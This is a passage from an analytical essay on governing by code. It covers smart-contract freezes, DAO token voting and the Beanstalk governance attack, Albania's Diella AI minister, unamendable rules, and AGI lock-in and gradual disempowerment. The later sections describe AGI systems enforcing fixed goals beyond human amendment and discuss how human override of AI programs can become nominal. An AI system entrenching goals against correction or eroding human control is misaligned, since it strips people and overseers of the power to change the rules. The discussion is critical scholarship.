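Companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion (45 per cent) of the roughly $6.3 billion stolen, much of it before the Abu Dhabi order. Gulf News' *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court* reports that Circle and another issuer, Tether, froze $2.7 billion immediately after the theft, and that American authorities later got a court's permission to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of it. The Abu Dhabi order may matter more for recovering money than for freezing it, because some companies will not return frozen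 assets without a court's authority. Binance has not disclosed how much it has recovered.

A list of 26,000 addresses will probably contain some mistakes. If 1 per cent belonged to innocent people, the owners of 260 wallets would suddenly be unable to use an exchange. They would at least know which court to complain to, unlike the woman whose 3 ETH Arbitrum's council might freeze by mistake. Courts normally let anyone affected by a freezing order ask them to change it, and a further hearing was due on 1 December. But hiring a lawyer in Abu Dhabi could easily cost more than a small wallet contains.

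### Requiring a way to stop the code

A legislature can avoid the problem in the table's last row by requiring developers to keep some control. The European Union has done so for the narrow purpose of data sharing. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers arrangements such as a carmaker selling a garage access to the data from a customer's car. Article 36 requires anyone who supplies a smart contract for carrying out a data-sharing agreement to include a way to stop or interrupt the contract. The contract must also resist errors and manipulation, control who can use it, and match the terms of the agreement.

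Article 36 would not cover Ana's escrow contract or Tornado Cash, since neither carries out a data-sharing agreement. A power to stop a program is also weaker than an appeal. If the garage has paid for a month of data it never received, stopping the contract prevents next month's payment but does not return the last one. If the carmaker holds the power to stop the contract, the garage must again trust the other side, which Szabo hoped smart contracts would make unnecessary. The parties could give the power to an independent person, but that person would need rules for when to use it.

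In November 2025, the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of the digital omnibus, the same package that would have loosened the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The article remains law until the member states and the European Parliament agree on a change.

### Agreeing in advance to accept the result

If people may sign away a jury trial or agree to arbitration, perhaps they may also agree never to challenge what a program does. Hinkes calls this "code deference" and takes it seriously because a lawsuit can do unusual damage to an organisation that runs on smart contracts. American courts expect the parties to preserve evidence, which could require freezing a contract when there is no technical way to do so. Anyone who has bought tokens from the organisation or built services on it also needs to know that its transactions are final.

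An encouraging precedent predates blockchains. Companies that ordered goods through electronic data interchange used to sign agreements not to dispute a contract merely because computers had made it. Hinkes found little evidence that anyone ever overturned such a waiver. But those companies gave up only an objection to how they had made their contract, and could still complain that the goods were bad.

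The DAO tried to secure deference to its code by staying outside the legal system, with no company, no officers and no checks on who its investors were. This makes it hard to know whom to sue, but a court may treat the investors as partners, each liable for everything the others did. If 1,000 anonymous investors cause a loss of $5 million and a claimant can identify only one of them, that investor could owe the full amount.

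Two later investment organisations registered as companies in Delaware and put in their written agreements that members would defer to the code. Members of MetaCartel Ventures accept the results of its smart contracts as final and promise not to sue over them, with exceptions for specified malfunctions. When one occurs, the disputed assets stay frozen while the members vote on what to do, and a member can still go to court over fraud or deliberate misconduct. A member who breaks the promise not to sue may have to pay the other side's costs.

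The LAO, the other organisation, treats whatever its smart contracts do as if a majority of members had approved it in writing. A member could therefore challenge an action by asking a court to correct the record of the vote, as it would correct a clerical error in a contract. Both organisations also let members leave with any of their money that has not yet been invested.

These agreements can't stop anyone from filing a lawsuit, but they can make suing financially unwise. Suppose a member has a 40 per cent chance of recovering $50,000, and her own lawyer costs $10,000. On average she gains $10,000 by suing. If she also had to pay the other side's $20,000 whenever she lost, she would lose $2,000 on average, so she probably wouldn't sue. This is a problem because the costs and the odds would deter her even if her complaint were valid.

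Hinkes also considers a more drastic arrangement, in which any lawsuit would automatically close the organisation and return everyone's original investment. Members whose shares had grown would then have a strong reason to settle complaints privately. But a member who put in 100 tokens and whose share is now worth 60 could get his 100 back by suing over an invented dispute, at the expense of those members. Hinkes suggests making members post a deposit that they lose if they trigger the closure improperly, but somebody would have to judge whether they did.

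Courts also limit what people can sign away. In American law, a waiver generally means knowingly giving up a known right, and parties cannot waive the duty of good faith or excuse each other from laws that protect the public. A private procedure for settling disputes must be fair, and judges have refused to enforce some that were illusory or imposed unreasonable delays. MetaCartel's agreement does not specify whether members may present evidence before the vote, so Hinkes thinks it is unclear whether a court would uphold that procedure. He concludes that perfect code deference is "for now, an impossible dream", but still worth approaching.

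Sillanpää objects on principle that the state lends individuals their freedom of contract, so they must use it within the rule of law. This argument works well against someone who asks a court to enforce a contract, but less well when a program enforces the contract without the state's help. It becomes stronger again if someone steals the program's funds and its users go to the police.

A stronger objection is that people agree to the code before they know what it will do, like the disability claimant in Pasquale's example. A promise to accept whatever the code did would have bound The DAO's investors to a loss they had not imagined. An agreement like MetaCartel's, with its exception for fraud, seems reasonable for professional traders, who can study a program, charge more for the risk and spread their money over many contracts. But somebody who puts her savings into a contract she cannot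 read accepts a risk she cannot estimate, and a court has good reason to question whether her consent should bind her.

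## Who can change the rules, and what follows if no one can

Someone who agrees to be bound by a program also accepts the power of whoever can rewrite it. If a small group can amend the rules, corrupting that group could be worth far more than bribing a judge, because one amendment affects every case. If nobody can, people may spend their lives under rules whose authors knew nothing about their circumstances.

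### Who votes in a DAO

DAOs commonly put changes to a vote, with one vote per token. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) used blockchain records to measure how unequally accounts hold those tokens. It reports Gini coefficients, which are 0 when every account holds the same amount and approach 1 when one account holds everything. The coefficient for token holdings was above 0.99 in the well-known DAOs Aave, Compound, Uniswap and ENS. After holders had chosen delegates, the coefficient for votes was above 0.94 in every DAO measured.

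These figures may overstate how concentrated power is, because the Gini coefficient is sensitive to nearly empty accounts. Suppose ten of 1,000 accounts hold all the tokens in equal shares, which gives a coefficient of 0.99. If another 99,000 people each open an account with a negligible amount, it rises to 0.9999, although the ten holders are no more powerful than before. The Nakamoto coefficient, which *SoK* (2025) defines as the smallest number of parties that together control a majority, is six in both cases. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) notes that this measure ignores how everyone outside that group shares the rest. Both coefficients are calculated here from accounts, so neither would change if one person owned five of the ten, or if an exchange held one of them for thousands of customers.

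The concentration of voting power among delegates is less alarming than it sounds. Germany's 630 members of parliament legislate for about 84 million people, so votes on German laws have a Gini coefficient above 0.9999. But Germans choose those members on equal terms, whereas a DAO delegate can please one large token holder at the expense of a thousand small ones.

Low turnout makes large holders even more powerful. If the owners of only 5 per cent of a token vote, a voter with more than 2.5 per cent decides the result alone. When Binance's request for its stolen money passed Arbitrum's threshold, the votes in favour came to about 1.6 per cent of the 10 billion ARB originally created. That figure understates participation, because many of the tokens are in Arbitrum's treasury and are not used to vote.

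Buterin criticises voting by coin holdings in *Moving Beyond Coin-Voting Governance*, another essay in *Proof of Stake*. A small holder has almost no chance of changing the result, so she has little reason to study the proposal. People who rely on a protocol but own none of its tokens have no vote. A token also combines a vote with a financial stake in the outcome, but markets can separate the two. Somebody can borrow tokens, vote with them and return them, and lose nothing if the decision makes the tokens worthless.

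In April 2022, an attacker used a similar method against Beanstalk, a protocol on Ethereum. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion for a single transaction, used it to acquire more than two-thirds of the votes and passed a proposal that handed over the protocol's funds. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. Its ordinary procedure took longer, but a two-thirds majority could use an emergency route with a one-day wait.

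Buterin recommends delaying amendments so that people who object have time to leave. If Beanstalk had required a week between the vote and its effect, users could at least have withdrawn their money. But a delay also holds up repairs. If a bug loses $1 million a day, waiting 30 days to fix it costs $30 million, which is why Arbitrum lets its council skip the wait.

Another remedy is quadratic voting. In one version, an account's votes equal the square root of its tokens. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) proves that this improves both the Gini and the Nakamoto coefficient. Suppose one person owns a million tokens and 1,000 others own 100 each. With one vote per token, the large holder has 91 per cent of the votes. With square roots, he has 1,000 votes against 10,000, or 9 per cent. But if he spreads his tokens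 over 10,000 accounts of 100 each, he has 100,000 votes, or 91 per cent again. The remedy therefore works only if an official checks that each account belongs to a different person, and others would have reason to corrupt that official.

A minority can also fork. In 2020, the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a blockchain for social media, along with a large stock of its tokens. The network's operators changed its software to stop those tokens from voting. Exchanges then voted with tokens their customers had deposited, and replaced the operators with people friendly to Sun. Many users moved to a fork called Hive, which copied most balances but not the company's. This freed them from Sun's control, but copying a land register would not free landowners in the same way.

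### Albania's machine minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a program called Diella would be a minister. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reports his promise that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100% free of corruption". His reasoning resembled Szabo's. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes him as saying that technology has no friends, does not accept coffee and does not fear reprisals, which he thought valuable in "a country of cousins".

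Diella began as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. As Pérez (2026) explains in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, the state's information-society agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI before the government gave it ministerial rank. The presidential decree behind the appointment made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a politician still held the legal power. When the government announced the appointment, it gave no details of how people would supervise the program or stop others from manipulating it. It is unclear whether Diella has ever awarded a contract by itself.

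A lawsuit soon raised the question of who is responsible for Diella. The actress Anila Bisha had lent her face and voice to the chatbot under a contract that expired at the end of 2025. She says the contract covered only e-Albania, and she wants €1 million for the government's later use of her likeness. According to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*, she sued the cabinet, the prime minister, a private company and the agency. A Tirana court refused to suspend Diella but let her case proceed. A company that loses a tender would likewise have to sue the people behind the program, which it can do only because Albania still has courts.

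By September 2026, the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. The allegation against the agency weakens Rama's argument, because whoever writes Diella's instructions or chooses its data can favour a relative without bribing the program, though it is not evidence that the program favoured anyone. Rama still defended Diella at the United Nations that month, saying it made the state more accountable (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)).

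### Rules that drift

A designer could prevent tampering by making the code impossible to change. But a rule whose text never changes can still have very different effects over time. Suppose a government exempts anyone who earns less than 20,000 coins a year from a tax. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, the real value of that threshold halves in

ln 2 / ln 1.03 ≈ 23 years

After a century of inflation, a fixed tax threshold is worth about a twentieth of what it was. If wages have kept up with prices, a tax meant for the better-off now falls on almost everyone with a job, although nobody decided to tax them.

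The US Constitution contains a threshold like this. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many federal civil cases worth more than $20, a sum unchanged since 1791. Legislatures also let inflation erode thresholds that they could easily raise. Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor Americans who are old or disabled, generally allows a single person no more than $2,000 in savings and other countable assets, a limit that has not risen since 1989. People with the power to amend a limit may therefore not use it, but if no one had that power, the limit's real value would certainly keep shrinking.

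A program could raise the threshold in line with a price index, but it would need an oracle to supply the index, and whoever calculated the index would gain power over the rule. Between 2007 and 2015, Argentina's government published inflation figures far below those of independent economists. Honest errors also accumulate. In 1996, a commission led by Michael Boskin estimated that America's consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year. At that rate, an indexed threshold would double in real value in about 63 years, and nobody could correct the formula if the code were fixed.

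A sunset clause, which makes a rule expire on a set date, forces people to reconsider it. In 1789, Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that every law should lapse after 19 years, so that the dead would not govern the living. Madison replied that people could not rely on their property rights if the laws behind them were always about to expire.

Ethereum's developers once built something like a sunset clause into their code. Their "difficulty bomb" would gradually have slowed the network until it was almost unusable unless everyone adopted new software. They meant it to speed the move away from mining, but the replacement took years longer than planned, and they postponed the bomb six times before making the switch in 2022. Each deadline forced them to decide, though they usually chose to wait. They could postpone the bomb only because people could change the code. If a pension program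 expired and nobody had the authority to renew or replace it, the pensions would stop.

### Unamendable rules with a court

Since 1949, Germany has placed some rules beyond amendment while keeping its judges. Two-thirds majorities in both legislative chambers can change most of its constitution, the Basic Law. But under Article 79(3), known as the eternity clause, no majority may change certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states.

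Someone has to decide which changes touch those principles. In 1968, parliament amended the Basic Law to allow secret phone tapping, with review by a body parliament appointed instead of by a court. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in 1970, with three judges dissenting, but ruled that the state must tell people they had been tapped once telling them would no longer endanger the purpose of the tapping. In 2004, the court accepted another amendment, which let the police bug homes, but struck down much of the statute that put it into practice because it did too little to protect intimate conversations.

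A program could easily check that nobody had edited the words "human dignity", but it could not use them to decide whether the police may listen to a couple in their bedroom unless somebody had already coded the answer. The German judges applied an old principle to surveillance methods its drafters had not considered, and could accept an amendment while rejecting part of the law made under it.

People who distrust judges can point out that the 1970 majority let parliament remove courts from decisions where citizens badly need them. Honduras is a worse example. Its constitution limited presidents to one term and prohibited amending that limit. In 2015, the Supreme Court declared the limit inapplicable, and the president ran again and won. A program that blocked his registration as a candidate would have followed the constitution better than the court did. Fixed code suits a term limit, which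 depends on a name and a number, much better than it suits a guarantee of human dignity. But the president could still have ordered officials to ignore the program.

### Goals that outlive their authors

Rulers have seldom been able to bind the distant future because they die and their successors want other things. If each generation of 25 years has a 5 per cent chance of abandoning the founders' rules, the rules have only a 13 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the work people do now, could remove this limit. It could allow an extreme form of lock-in, in which people can no longer change the rules they live under.

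One argument that an institution could keep its goals for millions of years or longer has three main premises. The first is that digital storage can preserve a detailed statement of goals almost indefinitely. The second is that developers could build AI systems that reliably pursue those goals. The third is that an institution made of such systems could become powerful enough that no rival could overthrow it. The conclusion is only that such an institution is possible, not that anyone will build it or that doing so would be good.

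Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how people might set one up:

1. They write a constitution and train an AGI that understands it and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. They give the AGI enough power to do so.
3. They store copies in several places, so that the loss of one does not matter.
4. As the working systems learn and change, they reload the original to check that the others still have the same goals.

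Keeping several copies protects well against random damage. Suppose each of seven copies has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted in any year, and the institution restores damaged copies every year to match the majority. Restoration would fail only if at least four copies were corrupted in the same year, which would happen about once in three million years. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so it doesn't cover a flaw in the original, which all seven would share.

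The premise about reliable goals is open to doubt because an AGI may not store its goals separately from the rest of what it knows. People's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and they shift with experience. The fourth step is meant to catch such shifts, but the original would have to judge a world it had never seen. An original from 2040 assessing a decision made in 2900 would need an explanation of the centuries in between, and it might be able to get one only from the systems it was checking.

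The premise about power is the hardest to assess, since nobody has seen a state without serious rivals or the threat of a coup. Holden Karnofsky, who finds lock-in plausible, conceded on his blog Cold Takes that his case for it was "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, which makes the argument more fully.

An AGI enforcing the rules could work out what "vehicle" or "dignity" means in a new case, which would avoid one of the main weaknesses of fixed code. It would also make the lack of amendment more serious, since people could not count on the system breaking down. But the same technology could enforce a sunset clause or the citizens' right to amend the constitution every 20 years. The outcome would depend on what the founders wrote, and founders who were sure of their values might leave such a right out.

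### States that no longer need their citizens

Citizens might also lose control of rules they still have the legal right to change. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and partly because states depend on them. Workers pay taxes, soldiers can refuse orders, and officials use judgement when they apply the law. If AI did these people's work, the state would have less reason to care what citizens wanted, even if elections continued and no AI system ever tried to seize power.

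A government could have less financial reason to avoid repression if most of its taxes came from AI companies instead of workers. Suppose it collects 90 coins from workers and 10 from AI companies, and repression would make workers a third less productive. Repression would then cost it 30 coins. If it instead collected 10 coins from workers and 90 from the companies, it would lose about 3. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to rentier states, which fund themselves with oil or similar income and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

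Rule by protocol would speed up part of this process by design. A clerk who refuses to cut off a starving family and a soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd are both obstacles to a cruel government. Replacing such people with programs in order to prevent favouritism would also remove those obstacles.

The most detailed reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which accepts that most people might lose power but doubts that everyone would. Some people would still own the AI companies and lead the governments. If their AI systems were truthful and did what they wanted, the systems would warn them that they were losing control, and these leaders would be few enough to coordinate. According to the essay, the argument is convincing only if it assumes either misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those people intended, or a small group of humans holding all the power. The essay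 also suggests that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

In the discussion below the essay, Jan Kulveit answered that formal power can stop being real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has little say over the money. Another participant objected that English kings did not lose power quietly, since Parliament's supporters beheaded one and drove out another. That makes the monarchy a poor example of gradual loss, but the monarchy still supports Kulveit's more limited claim that an office can keep its title and lose its authority.

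For most citizens, this disagreement may matter less than it seems. Someone whose benefit stops has no effective appeal whether twelve executives control the program or nobody does. But if a small group ends up with power, others can still pressure, persuade or overthrow its members.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios like this one include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, organised opposition and political conflict. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect a better outcome, because Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to use AI to predict and suppress unrest.

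*Position* (2026) proposes that governments pass a tax on AI use while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. In support, it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, shows that a state can have large resource revenues without neglecting its people, though Norway still needs its people to work. A tax would give people an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution also gives the state economic power over those who receive it. Someone who lives entirely on a state payment may go hungry if it stops, so she would need a right of appeal more than a worker who loses her savings but can still earn a living.

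Kulveit and colleagues also consider laws that require human oversight of important decisions. They expect these laws to be stopgaps, because companies and governments have more reason to evade them as compliance gets more expensive. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

Human emergency powers face a similar difficulty. A constitution could let an elected council switch off the program that pays pensions, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a nominal right to take a task back doesn't count unless people can do so in practice. Suppose the program replaced 1,000 caseworkers and the government kept 50 of them. If the council switched it off, claimants would wait about 20 times as long as they did before automation, so the council would hesitate even if the program were making serious mistakes. Keeping backup systems and trained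 staff, and rehearsing the change to manual work, would make the power more credible but use up some of the savings that automation was meant to bring.
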